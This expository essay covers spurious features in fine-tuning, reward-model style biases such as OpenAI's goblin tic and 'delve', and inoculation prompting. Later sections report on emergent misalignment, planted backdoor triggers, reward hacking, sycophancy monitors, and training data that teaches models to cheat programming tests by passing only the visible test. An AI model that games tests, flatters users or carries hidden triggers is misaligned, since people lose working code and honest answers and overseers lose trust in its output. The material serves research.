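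The study used nine training sets across three tasks: answering questions about a document, solving school mathematics problems, and following instructions with constraints such as "Write exactly 2 sentences". In some sets, an irrelevant feature marked the preferred answers, such as a date that the rejected answers lacked. Others covered only a narrow part of the task, such as mathematics problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. Each set had two versions, one with 10% of the data following the pattern and one with 90%. Training three models on every version with each of three methods produced 162 trained models.

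On document questions with an irrelevant word or date, SFT models scored about 0.40 to 0.48, while DPO and KTO models scored about 0.30 to 0.34. In mathematics, DPO and KTO did better than SFT at both levels. Accuracy on two of the three instruction tasks was very low throughout, so those tasks provide little evidence about how the methods compare.

More spurious data did not always reduce accuracy. On document questions, accuracy fell most when "no answer" was the preferred reply to every question that followed the pattern. In mathematics, accuracy often stayed about the same or rose slightly as the spurious share of the data increased from 10% to 90%. When the training answers were limited to 1 to 5, the preference methods lost a little accuracy, while some SFT models gained.

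The difference on document questions may be partly due to the training objectives. SFT trains only on the preferred answers, so the model learns to imitate a date along with the rest of the answer. DPO trains the model to widen the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers, which is easy to do using a date found only in the preferred ones. Shuieh and colleagues suspect something similar, but their results don't establish it. If this were the whole explanation, DPO should also have done worse in mathematics when only correct solutions contained a certain word.

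Differences in final accuracy can have other causes. SFT on short worked solutions could make a capable model worse at mathematics without any spurious cue, and the experiment had no version with 0% spurious data to check this. It also included only one training run for each combination, although D'Amour and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change how a model generalizes. The results are stronger evidence that no method is always safest than that any particular method resists spurious cues.

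### A score for each feature

In exploratory experiments from 2026, a researcher tried to predict which of two features a model would learn. The experiments used 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false claims. If every training passage is either Spanish code or English prose, language and content both predict the label. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code then shows which feature it uses.

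Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their features. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to label each passage X or Y. All four combinations were possible for 663 pairs of features. Training on each pair in both arrangements (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code) gave 1,326 contests.

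The result of a contest is a margin in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. For features i and j, the margin Dᵢⱼ is the average log-odds in favour of i's label over the two combinations left out of training. The researcher found that one number per feature, called its feature strength, predicts the margin fairly well:

Dᵢⱼ ≈ sᵢ − sⱼ

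Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Suppose language has a strength of 6 and code a strength of 4 (invented values). The difference is 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and the predicted probability that the classifier follows language is

1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The classifier should therefore give Spanish prose the label it learned for Spanish code about 88% of the time. The margin is an average over the two test combinations, which may differ. The median difference between them was 1.3 nats, which in this example would mean probabilities of about 93% and 79%.

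To test the rule, the researcher predicted each pair's result from strengths calculated without that pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs. The order was also consistent, because when feature A beat B and B beat C, A beat C in 98.4% of cases. These figures are high for features as different as capital letters, metaphors and medical topics.

The researcher also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state without changing its weights. For probes, the rule identified the right feature in 96.5% of pairs, and a feature's strength depended mainly on how far it moved the average internal state. The "please" example suggests why. The easy feature in that example contributed 3² to the total and the other 1², so the result on a polite impostor depended on 9 − 1. A probe's margin likewise depends roughly on the difference between the squares of two features'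 effects on the internal state.

Fine-tuning followed this pattern less closely. A single planted word or a fixed opening sentence had more influence than its effect on the average internal state would suggest. During fine-tuning, the model can learn to pick out one informative token, which a probe that averages over the passage can't do. A lexical cue can therefore have a strong effect even if it makes up very little of the text.

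### Why lying is a weak feature

Spanish and a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, both of which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If every false passage in a training set is also unemotional, a classifier trained to detect lies will probably detect tone instead.

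One explanation is that a single claim could make a passage count as false, while almost every word of a Spanish passage is evidence of its language. The researcher tested this by making the weaker feature more intense. In one experiment, the researcher trained the classifier on emotional lies and unemotional truths, then tested it on emotional truths and unemotional lies. Every sentence in one unemotional test passage was false, including a claim that clockwork engines installed under the Atlantic in 1812 cause the tides. The classifier still gave the passage the label for unemotional truths, with odds of about 270 to 1.

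Across all pairs, greater intensity moved fine-tuned classifiers toward the weaker feature by about 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of near-ties but few of the clear results. In the larger, 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, but most still ranked low.

Telling the model which feature to use worked better. The researcher added an instruction to the training prompt, such as "classify the passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else." In most cases this moved a fine-tuned classifier toward the named feature, and in the larger model it worked even when that feature was lying. The instruction barely affected probes, because it changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the passage. Inoculation prompting also names a behaviour during training,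 but it aims to keep that behaviour from becoming a default.

Adding training examples that break the correlation also helped. When the researcher added one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the intended feature, the classifier handled the other correctly in 69% of cases. The method consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, and most of the failures involved safety-related features.

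These results matter for classifiers that monitor AI systems. Suppose a developer wants to detect sycophancy, but every sycophantic training example comes from a conversation where the user seeks approval. The classifier may learn to detect the user's need for approval and miss sycophancy toward anyone else. A high score on held-out examples from the same conversations would not reveal the error.

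A feature's strength doesn't always determine which feature the model learns. The model learned mood when the training set paired confident passages with happy ones and hedged passages with sad ones, but it learned confidence when the researcher reversed the pairing. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of training runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

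An automated AI system did much of the project's work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. The researcher worries most about the process that generated the passages.

### From labels to open-ended replies

The same researcher tested whether feature strength also applied to open-ended responses, rather than just a classifier's fixed labels, by training models to behave differently on two kinds of passage, such as cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, the behaviour followed the same feature as the classifier's labels. DPO gave the same results as SFT on the clear-cut pairs tested with both. These checks used an earlier set of 21 features, and the ranking was less reliable when six features competed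 at once.

Ordinary training data contain many more than six features. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. A collection may also have its own vocabulary or layout. If the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, the model may treat formal language as a request for code.

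Researchers found behaviour in deployed models that is consistent with learning spurious lexical cues during fine-tuning. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of things to do in different weather by writing a program, apparently because the list repeated the word "if". Assistants should correct errors and write code when a user needs it, but neither prompt called for these responses.

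To find such cases, the researchers built a search tool called SURF. It starts with descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian", and has a language model write new prompts that combine up to five of them. A second model scores the target model's replies from 0 to 100 for a chosen fault. SURF then repeats the process, favouring descriptions that appeared in high-scoring cases.

The researchers kept 75 results from each search and counted how many showed the fault. Unjustified contradiction of the user appeared in 52% of the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. SURF deliberately looks for the worst prompts, so these are not error rates in normal use. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

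To check that the faults were not one-offs, Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version. Except in the searches for unnecessary mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced it only slightly. The models were therefore probably responding to something broader than the exact words.

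The developers of the commercial models have not released their training data, so the researchers could not confirm which features caused these replies. They could look for causes in Tülu 3, whose data are public. A second tool, TURF, takes a faulty reply and searches the SFT data for a prompt feature that accompanies the same behaviour. The researchers report that many failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation or a narrow set of examples used to represent a broad idea.

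Murray and colleagues also point out that training an assistant differs from classification. A film review has a correct label, but training examples for an assistant usually show that a behaviour is sometimes right without showing when it isn't. For instance, examples of polite correction don't specify how sure the assistant should be before it corrects someone. Developers can't measure how much a model relies on the wrong feature until they have decided when the behaviour is appropriate.

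### Cues that point to a kind of author

Open-ended training also lets a model infer who would have written the examples. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on logs from 1998, in which every reply about returns tells the customer to fax the receipt. The assistant could learn the shop's returns procedure. It could also learn to write like a shop worker in 1998, which might change its answer when someone asks which phone to buy.

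A reader could reach the second conclusion by sound reasoning. Suppose that in 1998, 1 in 2 replies about returns mentioned a fax, and that today 1 in 1,000 does. Each reply that mentions a fax then multiplies the odds in favour of 1998 by 500. If the odds started at 1 to 10,000, two independent replies of this kind would raise them to 25 to 1.

Gradient descent could lead to a similar result without carrying out this calculation. Pretraining text mentions fax machines alongside other signs of the 1990s. A change to the weights that makes all text with these signs more likely might lower the loss sooner than learning a new rule about returns. This example is only an illustration, and the actual result would depend on the model and the data.

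It is debatable whether the correlation in this example is spurious. The link between fax machines and the 1990s is real, and the logs contain no indication that the assistant should act as if it were in the present. But the shop wanted to teach a procedure, and advice about phones should not depend on how customers once sent receipts. By the standard of Veitch and colleagues, the assistant would be relying on a property that should not affect its advice.

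The inference can therefore be reasonable even when the resulting behaviour is a failure. This distinction affects how the shop fixes the problem. With "please", it needs examples of polite requests that are illegitimate and blunt requests that are legitimate. With the old logs, it could add recent conversations that mention the same procedure, or state the year in the training prompts so that the date offers another explanation for the old-fashioned replies. To check whether either change worked, the shop would have to test the assistant on subjects the logs never covered.

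## Words and styles favoured by reward signals

Most of the cues described so far are in the text a model reads, but a cue can also be a word the model writes. If responses containing that word tend to score well, training can make the word more common even when it doesn't improve the responses.

### How a word comes to earn reward

Suppose the shop's reviewers compare pairs of replies and tend to choose the warmer one. Many of the warm replies happen to open with "Great question!" A reward model trained on these choices can lower its loss by giving a higher score to any reply with that opening, even a curt or wrong one. When the shop then uses the reward model in reinforcement learning, each update makes the opening more likely.

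The usual formula for pairwise preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a reviewer picks one reply over the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

As an invented example, suppose reply a includes the date the customer's money will arrive and reply b doesn't. On content alone, a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.5, so under the formula the probability that a is preferred is σ(0.5), or about 62%. But b opens with "Great question!", for which the reward model adds 0.8. The probability for a falls to σ(2.0 − 2.3), or about 43%. The stylistic bonus outweighs the missing date, so reinforcement learning will favour the less useful reply.

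Optimization can make the phrase far more common than the reviewers would want. For two replies that differ only in the opening, the formula behind DPO implies that the bonus of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the opening by exp(0.8 / β), where β is the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1, that factor is about 3,000, so a phrase that originally opened 1 reply in 1,000 would open about three-quarters of them. Training may stop well short of this optimum.

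### OpenAI's goblins

The best-known example comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI was investigating its own products, using data that outsiders can't check.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

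With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. That option added a system prompt telling the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, OpenAI's chart showed goblin mentions under this personality rising by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere:

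(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt could explain some of this, since it asks for playful language. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

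Comparing responses to the same task is better than a simple count, but these responses did not differ only in whether they mentioned goblins. Those that did may also have been funnier or more vivid, and the reward may have favoured them for that. Replacing "goblin" with another word and rescoring the response would have distinguished the two explanations, but the company reports no such test. It also doesn't give the number of datasets. If there were 21, chance alone would produce 16 or more positive results (76.2%) about 1% of the time. If there were 210, the same percentage would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

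The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion. It concludes that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the rest of the model, and it proposes a loop that could have strengthened the habit further:

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
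|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | The company designed the reward for this purpose |
| Some rewarded responses contain the tic | Measured in the audit |
| The tic becomes more common in the model's responses | Measured with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers reuse the model's responses for SFT | Partly measured: GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins, but the company doesn't trace them to rewarded responses |
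| SFT makes the tic more common still | Inferred |

The parallel rise is consistent with transfer, but some other part of training could have raised mentions in both conditions. A run without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but the company doesn't mention one. It also doesn't say whether people or another model supplied the scores, or why the reward favoured creatures over other kinds of joke.

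### How far a trained word spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later trained the same word, "goblin", into small open models. They had a language model answer ordinary requests while always including the word, then fine-tuned the small models on the answers under 15 different system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B used the word in 60.1% of its replies under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts, which shows that a habit can spread well beyond the prompt used in training.

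By contrast, the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under a prompt for a playful mentor than under other prompts, so most of the habit stayed with that personality. Because this prompt resembles Nerdy, the result makes it less obvious that Nerdy training alone could have spread the word throughout ChatGPT. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training could change how far a habit spread. They trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training under one of three other prompts. The gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others averaged 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier stage.

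GPT-5.1 already used "goblin" more often than its predecessor, and GPT-5.5's SFT data also contained the word. Either could have made the habit part of the model's default behaviour and helped later training spread it. These experiments are only loosely comparable to ChatGPT's training, though, because they used SFT on examples that all contained the word, while OpenAI's account begins with a reward that only tended to favour it.

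### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. While searching for such data, it found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would therefore have removed useful ones too.

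These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring a personality removes the setting where a habit is most visible but doesn't undo what the model has learned.

The company therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the model was never to talk about goblins and various other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. PC Gamer compared this to a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5, since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The company removed the reward and filtered the data to prevent the problem in later models, but the April account has no results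 from a model trained after those changes.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI published its explanation, quotes evidence from outside the company. The model-comparison site Arena had plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models and confirmed the phenomenon in its own traffic. Arena gave the models no instruction to avoid the words.

The blogger then tried for about an hour to reproduce the habit and mostly failed. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and no reply mentioned goblins. The blogger took this as evidence against the theory that human feedback had caused the habit. But if 1 reply in 100 contained a goblin, a set of ten replies would contain none about 90% of the time. Several of the other tests asked for one-word answers, which leave no room for a metaphor.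 A company that handles a very large number of conversations could easily notice a habit that is too rare to show up in a short test.

### What reward models score highly

OpenAI has not released the Nerdy reward, but researchers can directly test other reward models that are public. Length was one of the first features to attract attention. In 2023, Singhal and others studied it in reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that it correlated with people's choices in preference datasets. The correlation doesn't prove that length itself matters, since longer answers may also contain more information.

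In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used counterfactual pairs to isolate the effects of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time. To add jargon, for example, the model turned a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". To account for unintended changes, they had the model rewrite each new version again without the feature and compared the two rewrites.

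The tests covered four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three general models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models chose the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average across the five features, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

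The training data partly explained the reward models' preference for structure and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators had picked the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight preferences like these into much stronger ones.

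The percentages alone don't establish amplification, because they measure only how often a version scored higher, not by how much. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. A reward model that had learned this bonus would score the jargon version higher in every otherwise identical pair. The reward model's disagreement with people is better evidence of a problem. When responses differed only in jargon, raters liked it less than the training labels would suggest, perhaps because jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise.

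The general models preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. People were evenly split, and the four reward models were close to the human rate. Using a general model as judge instead of a reward model may therefore replace one stylistic bias with another.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Tests of this kind only cover features that someone has thought to examine. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

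In one of the Gemma models, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "love" 4.34. Under the formula for pairwise preferences, that difference means a 55% chance that a reviewer would prefer "LOVE". At the low end, "pathologist" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres". "Pathologist" is an odd answer to the question, but there is no obvious reason for it to score nearly as low as "massacres".

The same part of the list contained "blacks". Christian and colleagues found that the models systematically gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people, Jews and homosexuals. They suspect this is an unintended effect of training against harmful content. If the training data mention these groups mostly in hateful responses, the reward model can learn to penalize the mention itself, like the filter described earlier that blocks harmless posts about minorities.

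The scores also tended to be too high for common tokens. The rankings differed widely between models, even those from the same developer, so an audit of one reward model may not apply to another.

One-word answers are an unusual input for a reward model. Christian and colleagues partly addressed this by using an automatic search to build longer high-scoring and low-scoring sequences, which had similar biases. Their method would still have trouble detecting a reward like OpenAI's, which may have favoured goblins only in playful metaphors. Detecting such a preference would require scoring the word in the kind of response where the model uses it.

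### Changes in style during training

A bias in the reward matters most if the trained model learns it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examined this in a model trained to argue about moral dilemmas using rewards based on its own judgements. On the second pass through the training data, the model responded to the same dilemmas in shorter sentences and a more categorical tone than on the first, with more verdicts and fewer open-ended analyses. The reward favoured words of necessity such as "must" more than any other feature.

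Half of the stylistic features that the researchers could replicate had a statistically significant link to the reward, and 82% of those changed in the rewarded direction. Across all the features, the correlation between reward and change was 0.61. But bulleted items became more common even though their link to the reward was slightly negative. A feature may spread because it accompanies something else that the reward favours, so a rise in a word's frequency does not by itself show that the reward favoured the word. OpenAI's comparison of scores is better evidence of this than its counts of goblin mentions.

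The design of the reward also affects which habits appear. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing stories. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58 with one method of scoring responses, but fell to 7.52 with the paper's own method, which compares responses in pairs and follows a curriculum. The first method also produced stray symbols mid-sentence, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. Few readers would prefer a story with such symbols, so human taste is unlikely to explain every habit that a reward encourages.

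### "Delve" and human feedback

Human taste more plausibly explains the words that made ChatGPT's prose recognizable. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts in PubMed for words whose use had surged since 2020. "Delves", for example, had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words by 2024. They excluded words whose surge had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and kept only those that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than people did when writing abstracts. That left 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores".

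The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so pretraining data probably weren't the main source of their overuse. A collection of regional varieties of English gave no support to the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of countries where annotators lived, such as Nigeria.

A comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 suggested that later training made ChatGPT's style more predictable to the model relative to human writing. For the base version, abstracts by people and by ChatGPT were about equally predictable (1.62 and 1.63, where higher values mean less predictable). For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable (0.89, against 1.05 for people's). But the chat version had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, and the difference could reflect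 any feature of ChatGPT's style.

If human feedback caused language models to overuse words such as "delve", people should prefer texts that contain them. In an exploratory study with 201 participants in India, Juzek and Ward found no significant preference overall. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated the word with AI.

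Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B models continue the same abstracts. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. For each of 30 abstracts, they then generated many versions and paired one containing many of the tuned model's characteristic words with one containing few. Participants in the Global South, where companies often recruit annotators, preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

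Even a preference this small could matter. It corresponds to a bonus of about 0.10, which would multiply the odds of the favoured style by 2.6 if β were 0.1 and by about 120 if β were 0.02. Juzek and Ward describe the preference as highly significant, but their main test treated 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their regression accounts for repeated raters and pairs, but it tests whether the average preference differs from 0 rather than from 0.5, the value for indifference. Its figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.56, which includes 0.5.

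The results also varied by word. When one version in a pair contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

Human feedback is therefore a plausible cause of these habits, but the evidence for it is weak. SFT could also have contributed, as it may have with the goblins. Researchers could check whether the words appear after SFT or only after preference tuning by using open models, such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish a version after each stage of training.

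### When people like the style

Some of these preferences may need no correction. In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people also preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists. A list can make steps easier to follow, so a reward model that favours lists may have learned what helps readers. Users who chose the Nerdy personality had asked for playful language. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the ban on mentioning goblins.

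Whether the preference is a fault depends partly on whose taste the model should reflect. Juzek and Ward point out that annotators tend to be young and live in the Global South, while most published complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. Nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so models may have sped up a change that younger writers had begun. Alternatively, hurried annotators may treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality. If so, they would choose differently if they had time to read the content, and the reward would reflect their working conditions more than their taste.

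People can also like a word at first and tire of it when it is repeated. An annotator comparing two responses can't see how many others contain the same joke. Someone who enjoys a single mention of goblins may reasonably choose the response containing it every time, and the model will learn to mention goblins everywhere. To notice this, a developer has to count words across many conversations, as OpenAI did after the launch of GPT-5.1.

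## Training prompts chosen for what they elicit

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer may still want to train on flawed examples because they can also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting is a way to train on such examples that uses a link the model already has between wording and behaviour.

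Suppose the shop's old agents made good refund decisions but were rude to everyone. The shop wants its assistant to learn the decisions without the rudeness. It leaves the logs as they are, adds an instruction such as "You are rude to customers" to every training prompt, and fine-tunes. It leaves the instruction out when the assistant starts serving customers. If the method works, the assistant decides refunds as the old agents did but stays polite.

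Two groups developed this idea independently and published it in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put it in the user's message when the model had a chat template, because in early tests this did less damage to the abilities they wanted to teach.

### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

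Both groups propose the same explanation. If the instruction already makes the model behave as the examples do, the model assigns the examples a higher probability, so training on them changes the weights less.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could work through the loss. It treats the probability of a logged reply as the probability of its tone multiplied by the probability of its decision.

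| Training prompt | Probability of a rude tone | Loss from tone | Probability of the logged decision | Loss from decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| "You are rude to customers" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

With the plain prompt, most of the loss comes from the rudeness, so early training would mostly make the assistant ruder. Adding the instruction removes nearly all of the loss from rudeness and leaves the loss from the decision unchanged. In the small classifier described earlier, each weight changed in proportion to one minus the probability of the right answer. By that measure, the instruction reduces the pressure to become ruder from 0.99 to 0.10 and leaves the pressure to learn the decisions at 0.50.

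Wichers and colleagues also sketch a formula for how much of the trait remains when the instruction is gone:

change in the trait = k × (level in the training examples − level the instruction elicits before training)

The left side is the change under ordinary prompts. The factor k is the share of the learning with the instruction present that carries over to prompts without it. Suppose 95% of the logged replies are rude, the assistant starts out rude 1% of the time, and k is 1. If the instruction makes the untrained assistant rude 90% of the time, training raises the rate under ordinary prompts by 5 points, to 6%. If the instruction makes it rude only 30% of the time, training raises the rate by 65 points.

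To test the formula, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but its responses became hardly any briefer. In a second test, the training responses were empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness kept the model from learning playfulness, as intended, but also from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to sound empathetic anyway. A good instruction therefore has to elicit the unwanted trait without eliciting the wanted one. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, although it fell a little where the effects were large.

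### Spanish, malice and planted triggers

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two harmless traits. They had a model rewrite the answers to school mathematics problems in capitalized Spanish, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 answered general chat prompts in capitalized Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it almost never spoke Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it often spoke Spanish but rarely used capitals. Every answer in the training data had both traits.

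They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, and the results depended on the test prompt:

| Trait requested in training | Wanted result | With "You are a helpful assistant" | With "Be concise" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Capitalized English | 35% | 75% |
| Capitals | Uncapitalized Spanish | 100% | 96% |

Two words in the test prompt more than doubled one of the success rates, so a single test prompt can give a misleading picture of how selective the method is.

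The two traits need not occur in the same example. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

The experiments on emergent misalignment used three datasets: insecure code, reward hacks, and unusual but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made models misaligned, even the third, which contained nothing harmful. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example removed most of the misalignment in all three cases. To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight open questions 100 times each and had another model rate the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They counted scores under 50 as misaligned.

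The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. The researchers intended this because they wanted to keep the narrow skill and block only the malice. It also indicates that the method suppresses only what the instruction names, which may be less than the developer wants. Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by explaining away the apparent bad intent in the data. Stating the year in the prompts for the shop's 1998 logs would work the same way.

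This explanation also fits an earlier finding by Betley and others that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the training prompts said it was for teaching. Tan and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching context, so that context had probably acted as an inoculation prompt by accident.

Inoculation also weakened a backdoor (a planted trigger). The dataset held 6,000 insecure programs, each with a trigger string in the user's message, and 6,000 secure programs without it. The most useful instruction was to be malicious "but only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". When every training example included this instruction, the trigger later had little effect under neutral system prompts. A defender could use the same instruction without knowing the trigger or which examples contained it. Telling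 the model only that it was malicious worked much less well, presumably because half of the examples contradicted this.

### Four flawed datasets

The experiments by Wichers and colleagues are closer to the problems a developer might meet, because each dataset combined a useful skill with a fault in how the examples were chosen or scored. They used small models and at least five training runs for most results.

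The first dataset taught a model to cheat on programming tests. Each problem came with one visible test, and each example answer passed only that test. For instance, one problem asked for the smallest prime divisor of a number and tested it on 10, and the example answer always returned 2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a model without instruction training, and counted a solution as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. All four inoculation prompts they tried increased correct solutions and reduced cheating. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned to follow the format and write valid code.

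The second dataset contained a spurious correlation much like the one in the refund logs. Llama 3 8B had to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and each prompt listed the review's topics, such as "food" or "ambiance". The researchers kept only reviews that listed "ambiance" and had a score of 3 or 4, or that didn't list it and had a score of 0 to 2. They then tested the model on reviews with the reverse pattern, where relying on the word lowers accuracy.

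The model was told about the shortcut in an inoculation prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". Over at least ten runs, the best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Describing the correlation worked better than ordering the model to give those reviews a higher score, and naming a wrong topic was much less effective. The method also worked on a version where "food" was the misleading topic and the prompts listed no topics, so the model had to find the cue in the review.

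The same approach might help the shop less. In the restaurant data, "ambiance" only narrows the score to two or three values, so the model still has to read the review to choose among them. In the refund logs, "please" fully predicts the decision, so an assistant told to refund everyone who writes "please" would already get every log right. That would leave almost no loss from which it could learn the refund policy. Inoculation might keep the assistant from learning the shortcut, but the shop would still need other examples to teach the policy.

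In the third dataset, users asked Gemma 2B to check a greatest common divisor. The user was always right, and every example reply began with praise and agreement. Training on these replies taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced this, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Prompts that told it to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement, so here too the method acted on the behaviour that the instruction named.

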